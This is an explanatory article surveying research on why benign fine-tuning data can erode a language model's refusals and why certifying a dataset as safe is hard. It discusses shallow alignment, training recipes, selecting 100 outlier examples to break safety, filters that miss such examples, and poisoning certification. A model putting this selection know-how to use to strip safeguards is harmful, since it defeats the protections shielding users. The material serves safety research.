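# Why it is hard to specify and verify that benign fine-tuning data is safe

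## How harmless training data can weaken a model's safety

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better or answers in a particular style. Businesses use it to turn general chat models into customer-service assistants or coding tools. Companies such as OpenAI have sold it as a service in which the customer uploads examples and gets access to a modified model. The starting model has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests such as those for malware or help with fraud. Since 2023 researchers have known that fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the customer supplies a *benign dataset*, one whose prompts and answers contain nothing that reads as harmful. *Safety degradation* is the resulting rise in harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour, compared with the model before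 fine-tuning. Carefully reading every example is therefore not enough to establish that a dataset is safe.

### Fine-tuning, refusal and the measurement of harm

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, which number in the billions, to lower this loss:

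$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the target answers. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the *gradient* (how the loss on those examples changes with each parameter), moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate controls the length of the step. The *training recipe* consists of the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, the random seed and the other settings of the run.

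The fine-tuning loss is summed only over the customer's examples. It has no term for harmful requests, so it doesn't penalize the model if it stops refusing them. Whether the model still refuses depends on how the parameter changes happen to affect its responses to those requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA is popular because it takes fewer computing resources, but it also restricts how the model can change, which matters for safety.

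Safety training often uses the same loss. Developers mix ordinary examples with harmful prompts paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. Many developers then train the model further on ratings of its own answers. The resulting refusals are quite formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

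Two measures of harm recur in this research. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. The *harmfulness score* is the average rating that a judge, usually another language model, gives the answers, from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full harmful help). The simple way to identify refusals for the attack success rate is to search the answers for stock phrases, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with each model's style. When He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the whole of one benign dataset, phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 60.7%, while counting only the answers that a judge model scored 5 gave 44.8%.

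### The first demonstration

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) brought the effect to light by fine-tuning two leading models of the time on two ordinary instruction datasets. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which let them change only the number of passes through the data. They also updated all of Llama-2-7b-Chat's parameters, using the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. One dataset, Alpaca, contains 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. The other, Dolly, contains about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks, including a question about how many strings a violin has.

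After training each model for one pass through the data, the researchers gave it 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They reported both the harmfulness score and a "harmfulness rate", the share of answers with the top score of 5, which is in effect a strict attack success rate.

| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate, before → after | Harmfulness score, before → after |
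|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |

(The starting figures for one model differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The average score of 1.79 understates the harm. The model still refused most requests, but it helped fully with a minority, and the 16.1% of answers that scored 5 account for about four fifths of the average's distance from 1. Openly harmful data did much more damage. Five passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of answers scoring 5 to 88.8%. The benign result was troubling because it could happen without anyone intending it.

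Both models are now long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. They counted refusal as weakened if the attack success rate rose by at least ten percentage points. By that standard, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, and Dolly did so in 18 of 21, with a median rise of 22 points for each. School maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusal, although GSM8K raised the attack success rate by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

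Other studies have found that training on maths data weakens safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in two older models after training on GSM8K, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety degradation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues also trained that model on GSM8K with LoRA, but it complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests. The training recipes or the safety tests presumably differed, but it is hard to say which.

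### Why refusals weaken

In 2023 Qi and colleagues speculated that harmless data might weaken safety through catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, or because of a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* still treats the problem as forgetting and borrows its remedies from research on forgetting.

The information that a request is harmful seems to survive fine-tuning but to have less effect on the answer, so at least one simple explanation, that the model forgets which requests are harmful, now looks wrong. Cao and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models,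 including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. However, a probe shows what a model's states contain, which may differ from what the model uses.

That location fits an explanation called shallow safety alignment, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test prompts, but to only 2.1% when they forced each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". So safety training can get most of its effect by making such openings likely, and a modest change to the opening tokens can remove that effect. When they fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest gradients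 and changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. That experiment used harmful data, so applying its result to benign data is an inference. *ShallowDefend* (2026) nevertheless treats shallowness as a known property of current models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed refusal-style opening can halve a damaged model's attack success rate without retraining.

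Another explanation is that training on harmless instructions makes a model more compliant in general. An instruction dataset consists of thousands of requests with answers, and in experiments it often contains no refusals because researchers such as He and colleagues filter them out beforehand. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this compliance can spread from harmless requests to harmful ones. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to refuse them, and then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, the attack success rate after training was 69%. With the same keywords in a block at the end, it was 5%, although the original model had refused both kinds of instruction about equally often (91% and 94%). They think a model can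 learn to ignore keywords in a fixed place, but when the keywords are scattered it can fit the answers only by refusing less in general.

The experiment had only one run per condition, and in the main tests ordinary benign data did only modest damage. It therefore shows that the push can carry over, but not that this happens with Alpaca. The result is also compatible with shallow alignment, since a general tendency to comply would show first in the opening words of a response.

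### How much is due to the training recipe

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that benign data does not inevitably harm safety and blame much of the harm on poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. A standard recipe gave attack success rates, measured by phrase matching, of 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. The best recipes they found reduced these to 4.62% and 8.08%, with little change in general ability. LoRA reduced the Dolly rate to 3.72%. Keeping a running average of the parameters during training, so that the model strays less from its starting point, gave lower rates still, 2.70% for Dolly and 3.08% for Alpaca. They propose that refusals survive only in a fairly narrow region around the original parameters, and that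 large steps or small batches move the model out of it. In support, they added random noise to the parameters and found that refusals collapsed well before general ability did.

Qi and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches made Alpaca more damaging. But the 16.1% in the table above came from the recommended settings, so ordinary carelessness cannot fully explain the damage. Even with Kim and colleagues' best recipes, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 still had rates of 13.27% and 18.27% on Dolly, down from 63.46% and 49.04%. Their results also show that the data matter, since two samples of a third instruction dataset, ORCA, gave rates of 0% and 0.19% without any special precautions.

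LoRA gives partial protection. Cao and colleagues found a median rise of 22 points in runs that all used LoRA, though full fine-tuning of the same models was worse. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA limits the early damage from small datasets but protects less as the data grow.

Some theorists go further and argue that the degradation is inherent in fine-tuning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much capability fine-tuning can add without reducing safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a proof that, under stated conditions on the model and the task, loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable", even if the first training steps barely change the model along the directions in parameter space on which safety depends. This result conflicts less with the optimists' view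 than the word "inevitable" suggests, because the best training recipes reduced the degradation on Dolly and Alpaca but did not eliminate it.

The evidence on fine-tuning recipes is thinner than either side's confidence suggests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, and that published results disagree on whether more passes through the data help or hurt. Cao and colleagues repeated their runs with three random seeds. For the same model and dataset, results differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, and in 4 of 40 cases the seed alone determined whether refusal counted as weakened.

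On balance, the damage seems to depend on the combination of data, starting model and training recipe. People who train models can do a lot to reduce it by choosing better settings. Vouching for a dataset is harder, because the same Dolly file is fairly harmless under one recipe and plainly harmful under another. A claim that a dataset is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting model and recipe.

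### Two readings of "fairness safeguards"

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that 100 well-chosen benign examples can damage a model's safety far more than the full dataset they come from, and that most existing defences fail against them. Near the end of its introduction, the paper calls for research on "robust fairness safeguards". It uses the phrase only once, doesn't define it, and doesn't otherwise discuss fairness in the usual sense of equal treatment for groups of people. The abstract has "robust alignment safeguards" instead, so "fairness" may simply be a slip. The phrase is still useful because it has two sensible readings, and both point to something missing.

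Someone who audits a bank's lending model for fairness has to choose a criterion (such as equal access to credit for applicants from two districts), a measure (the approval rate), a threshold (a gap of at most five percentage points) and a population (last year's applicants). People may dispute any of these choices, but once the auditor has stated them, others can check the result. Fine-tuning has no comparably settled standard. Suppose a provider sets a ceiling of 5% on the attack success rate but doesn't specify the test prompts. The Llama model that Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly with their best recipe passes on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, with a rate of 4.62%. The same model fails on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get round safety training, with a rate of 48.85%.

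The phrase could also mean a safeguard that does not itself treat groups of data unfairly. A *dataset audit*, which is any check on the data before training, may work by removing *outliers*, the examples that a chosen score ranks as far from the rest. An example can be an outlier because it endangers the model's refusals, or because its author writes in a less common language or works in a small specialist field. If an audit protected refusals by discarding mostly one community's examples, the attack success rate would not reflect that loss. Detecting it would require comparing *flag rates*, the share of each group's examples that the audit marks for removal. The two kinds of fairness may also conflict, since a stricter limit on degradation is a reason to remove more data, and the removals may not fall evenly across groups.

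## What a safety certificate for a dataset would have to state

A *safety certificate* for a dataset is a checkable statement that training on it, under stated conditions, keeps safety degradation below a stated limit. Whoever writes one faces the same kind of choices as the lending auditor. Let $D$ be the dataset, $M$ the starting model, $s$ the random seed and $r$ the rest of the training recipe. Let $T(M,D,r,s)$ be the model that comes out of the run. Let $Q$ be the test distribution, meaning a source of harmful prompts together with a fixed way of generating and judging the answers, and let $H_Q$ be a model's attack success rate on it. Then $D$ is safe for $M$, $r$ and $Q$, up to a limit $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, if

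$$\Pr_{s}\big[\,H_Q(T(M,D,r,s)) - H_Q(M) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The certificate would state that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of random seeds, training raises the attack success rate by no more than $\varepsilon$. For example, it might cover training Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on the 14,624 Dolly examples that remain after removing safety-related ones, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. It would then state that in at least 95% of seeds, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues put together in 2023, will rise by no more than five percentage points.

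Every shorter version of the certificate's statement is true under some conditions and false under others. This includes "Dolly is safe", the version a data supplier would prefer.

### The starting model and the recipe

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models of similar size on a random sample of 10,000 Alpaca examples, using the same LoRA settings for each. They measured attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts.

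| Model | DirectHarm4, before → after | HarmBench, before → after | HEx-PHI, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.75% → 23.75% | 3.50% → 21.50% | 5.86% → 14.83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.00% → 61.75% | 9.50% → 47.50% | 7.93% → 34.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.50% → 61.75% | 6.50% → 51.50% | 10.69% → 51.38% |

They describe the first result as no "obvious safety drop" and the last as severe degradation. The first description is generous, since the HarmBench rate rose sixfold, but the contrast between the models is real. The rates before training were close together and gave no hint of it. The two Llama models are successive releases from one developer, so a provider that moved its service from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 could not carry its old certificates across. (The Dolly results in the same experiment are less useful here. The unfiltered figures for Qwen2.5 match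 those for Llama 3 after one of the filters, to the second decimal on all three tests, which looks like a copying error.)

Fine-tuning may harm some models more than others partly because they received different amounts of safety training. *LoX* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for a model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned on 65,600. The harm also depends on how familiar the answers are to the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had Llama-3.2-1B write new answers, and trained the same model on them. This did much less harm than training on the original answers. If the danger lies partly in how far the target answers differ from what the model would have written anyway, no one can measure it without specifying the model.

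Training settings affect safety in ways that are hard to reduce to a rule. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Dolly examples selected for their expected damage, harm rose with the learning rate and levelled off above $5\times10^{-5}$. They tried batch sizes from 2 to 40, and those between 10 and 20 did the most damage. But when they mixed a few selected examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches did more damage. A certificate that covered "any batch size of at least 10" based on the second experiment would allow the most harmful batch sizes from the first.

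A higher learning rate can also reduce harmfulness. Guan and colleagues took the model that the 100 selected examples had damaged and trained it again on 2,000 examples from Asclepius, a clinical question-answering dataset. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ in this second stage, the harmfulness score ended at 3.39. With four times that rate, it ended at 2.78, presumably because the larger steps overwrote more of the earlier damage. An undamaged model they trained on the clinical data alone scored 1.31.

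That result also shows a weakness in the definition above. The clinical data made the damaged model safer, so it would pass even with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, but the customer would still have a model scoring around 3. The definition limits only the *rise* in harm, so it ignores any harm already present. It also lets small rises accumulate. Four successive rounds of fine-tuning, each validly certified to raise harm by no more than five percentage points, could add twenty. A provider can close both gaps by measuring every rise from its own original release, or by adding an absolute ceiling on $H_Q$.

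### The test, the average and the seed

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on three random samples of 1,000 Alpaca examples each. On average, the training made the model less safe on DirectHarm4, where the attack success rate rose from 11.00% to 26.25%, but slightly safer on HEx-PHI, where it fell from 7.93% to 5.17%. Someone could therefore certify Alpaca as safe, without misreporting any result, by testing only on HEx-PHI.

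Even with $Q$ fixed, an average can hide a large increase in harmful answers to one kind of prompt. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test prompts ask for malware, and that fine-tuning produces 20 new harmful answers, all to those prompts. The overall rate of harmful answers rises by two percentage points, which many people would accept, but the rate for malware prompts rises by forty. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) generalizes this problem. For each safety prompt, it takes a known safe answer and measures the degradation $d_i$, the drop in the log-probability that the model assigns to that answer. It proves that a limit $\mu$ on the average degradation allows a share $\alpha$ of prompts to exceed a higher threshold $\tau$ whenever $\alpha\tau < \mu$. With an average limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, almost half of the prompts could exceed the threshold.

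Their alternative is to limit the share of prompts that get much worse:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\tau\}\ \le\ \alpha$$

The sum counts the prompts whose degradation exceeds $\tau$. The main experiments use $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely. A dataset certificate could use this form or state a separate limit for each category of harm.

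Entesari and Fazlyab build the condition into the training program rather than using it to judge data. At each step, the program checks whether the ordinary update would push the model towards breaking the limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee is exact only if the program evaluates all the safety examples at every step. In practice it uses small random batches, and sampling noise can then cause the model to break the limit, so they suggest leaving a margin. In their main comparison, half of the task data was openly harmful. That is a harder case than benign data in one respect, but the test doesn't show whether the method works on benign data. Any assurance the method gives applies to the training recipe and the safety examples it uses.

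The failure probability $\delta$ allows for differences between seeds. *Evaluation Consistency* repeated each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over Dolly, the share of 440 harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. If a provider had set a ceiling of 0.78, the same file would have passed or failed depending on the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model when it chose its words with some randomness, and this spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. For the Llama models, the randomness also raised average harm. The description of $Q$ should therefore include the settings for generating answers.

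A provider could fix the seed in advance and drop $\delta$. The certificate would then describe a single run and the single model it produces, which would be simpler to test.

How much extra harm is tolerable depends on who will use the model and what it can do, so a provider has to defend its choice of $\varepsilon$ on those grounds. No experiment can settle the value. Cao and colleagues counted a rise of ten points as weakened refusal, but that was a convention for sorting results.

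### Why safety does not pass from a dataset to its parts

Guan and colleagues' main experiment shows that a safety certificate for a large dataset would not cover every selection from it. They measured the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat before training and after training on different amounts of Dolly, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training data | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
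| None | 1.18 |
| All of Dolly | 1.61 |
| 100 random examples | 1.21 |
| 100 selected examples | 3.71 |

The 100 examples were selected using a measure that combines the size of each example's gradient with the length of its answer. If the rise is limited to half a point, the whole dataset passes and a random sample passes comfortably, but the selected sample, which is less than 0.7% of the file, exceeds the limit by a factor of five. Alpaca showed the same pattern, with scores of 1.38 for the full data, 1.13 for 100 random examples and 3.47 for 100 selected ones.

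The run on the full dataset differs from the run on the selected examples in the number of training steps as well as the choice of examples, because a pass over 14,624 examples takes far more steps than a pass over 100. The runs on random and selected examples used the same number of examples, so the 2.5-point difference between their scores came from the choice of examples alone.

A dataset that makes a model much less safe can also contain a large subset that makes it safer. Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly with a different score and trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 at each end of the ranking. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 12.75% for the original model and 79% after training on 10,000 examples. It was 91% after training on the top 1,000 and 2% after training on the bottom 1,000. A certificate therefore has to refer to one exact file. No one can test every subset,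 since Dolly has roughly $10^{258}$ subsets of 100 examples.

This matters in practice because people who train models rarely use a whole public dataset. They remove duplicates, keep the longest answers, or pick the examples that look most useful for their task. A result for random samples does not show that these subsets are safe if the selection rule happens to favour examples that make the model less safe.

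It is also the reason why approving examples one at a time cannot add up to a certificate. Suppose that a reviewer could measure the effect of each example exactly. Let $h(\theta)$ be a smooth measure of harm on $Q$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\eta$ be the learning rate, and let $g_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of example $i$. If the program trains on one example at a time, the total change in harm is approximately

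$$\Delta h \ \approx\ -\eta \sum_{t} \big\langle \nabla h(\theta_t),\ g_{i_t}(\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

Here $i_t$ is the example used at step $t$, and the angle brackets denote how closely two directions agree. Approving examples individually goes wrong in two ways, though it is tempting because the expression looks like a sum of separate contributions, one per example.

To keep the total effect of 14,624 examples under five percentage points, the reviewer would have to limit each example to an average of about 0.0003 points. No test of a model's behaviour can detect an effect that small, so every example would pass on its own, even in a file that fails as a whole.

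The second problem is that the contributions are not really separate. Each term depends on $\theta_t$, the model after training on all the earlier examples, but a reviewer who scores examples before training has only $\theta_0$. Guan and colleagues found that the surrounding data can matter a lot. Replacing 20 examples (1%) in a sample of 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples with selected ones raised harm significantly, and adding as few as five safety examples to the selected ones reduced it. When they trained on more and more of the top-ranked examples, harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined, although their score placed each added example among the more dangerous in the dataset.

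*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a theoretical reason to distrust scores computed at the start. Its proof concerns data whose gradient initially has almost no component in the few directions in parameter space on which safety depends, so a check at the start would find nothing wrong. But the gradient changes as the model moves. After a short training time $t$ the displacement is

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \ \approx\ -t\,g \;+\; \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

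where $g$ is the gradient of the whole fine-tuning loss at the start and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes from place to place. The first term avoids the sensitive directions by assumption. The second need not, and if it does have a component there, the model drifts into them at a rate that grows with $t^2$. Harm grows with the square of the drift, so it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

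The paper's conclusion that better data curation cannot fix the problem goes further than its proof. The theorem assumes that the second term points into the sensitive directions, but whether it does depends on the data, which determine $g$. The experiments did not measure this because it takes too much computation for models of this size. The proof also covers only the early part of training and assumes a starting model that is already optimal for safety. A practical score based on the theory separated some harmful datasets from harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but it did not clearly pick out 100 damaging Alpaca examples, and it showed no clear relation to harm under LoRA. Computing the score also requires the change in the model's weights, which is available only after training. Zhang and colleagues' bottom thousand is evidence that the choice of data can make a large difference. The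 argument still undermines dataset audits in a narrower way, because it implies that a clean result at the starting point does not show that the rest of the run will be clean.

Removing the worst examples from a dataset may not be enough to make it safe. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies a related problem, in which models become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice rather than benign data. Training on 5% of the examples was enough to reproduce roughly the full misalignment rate, though 1% was not. Some examples contributed more than others, but training only on those with low influence still produced a misaligned model. If benign data behave the same way, different subsets of a dataset can cause the harm, and no single example is necessary for it.

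### Guarantees against poisoned data

Machine-learning researchers have methods that come with proofs about training data. They developed them to defend against *data poisoning*, in which an attacker slips examples into a training set to change the model's behaviour. The problem partly resembles that of benign fine-tuning, because the attacker's examples may look innocent.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who first removes outliers and then trains a simple classifier on what remains. The attacker sees the clean data $C$, which has $n$ examples, and adds a set $P$ of limited size. Any added example that falls outside a permitted region $F$ gets thrown out. They bound the classifier's error on new data, approximately, by

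$$\max_{P\subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\,L(\theta;\,C\cup P)$$

This is the loss that remains when the attacker chooses the worst examples that can pass the filter and the defender then fits the best model to all the data. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the certified error was at most 7% even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The guarantee was much weaker for text. In a collection of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

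Steinhardt and colleagues' bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to resemble test error, and that outliers in the *clean* data don't strongly affect the model. The second assumption fails for benign fine-tuning, because the examples Guan and colleagues selected are outliers in clean data and affect the model very strongly. The bound also requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal minima where training can get stuck, but language models have non-convex losses. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bounds to compare defences at the design stage, and advise against treating them as guarantees for a deployed system.

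A different approach works with any kind of model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate partitions, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. They train one model on each partition and let the models vote on every new input. Adding or deleting one training example changes one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result cannot change until the attacker has made more than

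$$\rho=\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $b$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

If models trained on 1,000 partitions vote 600 to 400, each insertion or deletion can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so 100 of them can bring the vote to 500 to 500. The original answer is therefore guaranteed against 100 insertions or deletions if it wins ties, and 99 if it doesn't. Rewriting an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and may affect two partitions, so the same vote is guaranteed against only about 50 rewritten examples. The proof requires training to be repeatable, with fixed seeds and a fixed order of examples. The size of the guarantee depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions for handwritten digits, but only nine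 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting over partitions is within a constant factor of the best possible defence for large datasets.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method to language models. *Stability* means that no permitted change to the training data can alter the generated text, and *validity* means that no permitted change can produce a particular harmful text. Validity is easier to guarantee, because an attacker who wants one specific answer has to get enough models to vote for it. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 small models, 100 each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models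 call a wrong tool. An answer took 0.3 seconds from one model and 150 seconds from all 500 on a single processor, but running the models in parallel removes the delay.

They also looked at the first token of the answer, where much of the effect of safety training seems to occur. Using 20 models trained on human preference data, they measured how often an attacker who could make nine changes provably could not force a chosen harmful opening. The basic method certified between 26% and 55% of prompts, depending on the model. The share rose above 90% when they assumed that the attacker had to use the same nine changes to succeed on many prompts at once.

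A poisoning certificate cannot show that a benign dataset is safe, and better proofs would not change that. It compares the original dataset with an altered version and bounds the difference between the models they produce, but it assumes that the model trained on the original is acceptable. In benign fine-tuning, the harm comes from the original data. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 models in the worked example comply with a request for malware and 400 refuse. The majority vote is to comply, and the theorem guarantees that switching it to refusal would take about 100 changes to the data.

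Using the model before fine-tuning as the safe reference point would not make the method work. That model corresponds to an empty dataset, so the customer's entire file would count as the attacker's insertions, and the method would have to tolerate all of them. It can tolerate changes to at most half the file, because the tolerance $\rho$ can never exceed half the number of partitions, and each partition needs at least one example if its model is to learn anything.

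Voting might still reduce the damage in some cases. If a large and otherwise harmless file contained 100 bad examples, the partition rule would scatter them, and few of the models would be trained on more than one. Partitioning would not help with the Dolly data in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where even random samples of 1,000 examples raised the attack success rate against Llama 3 on DirectHarm4 from 12.75% to 37%. The harm in that data is spread through the file, so every partition of that size would contain some of it.

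### Guarantees for trained models, and limits on filters

The closest existing match to the definition comes from work on training methods. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr\big[\,g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le 0\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is the model that their procedure produces from a set of prompts $D$, and $g$ is its expected harm minus a tolerance. The procedure first splits the prompts into two parts. It trains a candidate model on one part, under a harm limit that is deliberately stricter than the real one. The candidate then answers the prompts in the other part, a second model scores the answers for harm, and the procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is within the tolerance, it releases the model.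 Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the model they started with.

The guarantee in this formula comes from the held-out test at the end, so although it looks like a dataset certificate, it does not establish whether $D$ would be safe if someone else trained on it. The probability is also over the random draw of prompts, whereas a dataset certificate holds the data fixed and varies the seed. Harm is defined by the scoring model's ratings, so errors in those ratings carry over into the guarantee. Entesari and Fazlyab's objection applies too, because $g$ is an average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that methods of this family, known as Seldonian algorithms, can certify the models they return but cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained. The publisher of a dataset such as Alpaca does not control how others train on it, so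 the publisher cannot offer this guarantee for the resulting models.

Even a sophisticated filter may be unable to certify a dataset as safe by reading it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit for the related task of filtering prompts. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish prompts designed to elicit harm from benign ones. It finds similar barriers for filters that inspect a model's answers. The difficulty is that a filter with less computing power than the model may be unable to determine how the model will interpret a text.

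The theorem concerns prompts and answers, so it does not cover training data, although a quick check of training data also has to anticipate the outcome of a much longer computation. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, not that Llama or Qwen is one of them. Unlike the filters in the theorem, an auditor of training data can use as much computing power as the process under examination. With the file, the starting model and the recipe, the auditor can run the training under several seeds and test the resulting models. For a service that accepts uploads, that means paying for several training runs per file, and paying again whenever the provider replaces the starting model.

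## Checking examples by what they say

Training several trial models for every uploaded file takes a lot of compute, so it is natural to check the text first. A content filter estimates whether the wording of each example, taken separately, is harmful. Google's Perspective API returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's Moderation API returns a flag. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained for this, classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The auditor then removes the flagged examples.

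Filters like these catch openly harmful data well. With benign data they fail for a reason that has nothing to do with their accuracy. Guan and colleagues ran the Perspective and OpenAI tools on the benign examples they had selected, and got much lower toxicity scores and fewer flags than for a standard harmful dataset. Yet training on the 100 examples from Dolly did slightly more damage than training on openly harmful ones, which gave a harmfulness score of 3.55. The filters made no mistake, because the examples really are harmless to read, and a perfect filter would have passed them too. (Filters also make ordinary mistakes, such as flagging harmless text because of its dialect.)

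A model judge is more flexible because it is a general-purpose language model that the auditor instructs in plain words. It can look at many examples together and answer a broader question, such as how training on them would change a model. But Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that, in practice, people often give the judge only a few selected examples. A judge used this way can still miss anything that is visible only across the whole file.

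### Answers that train a model out of refusing

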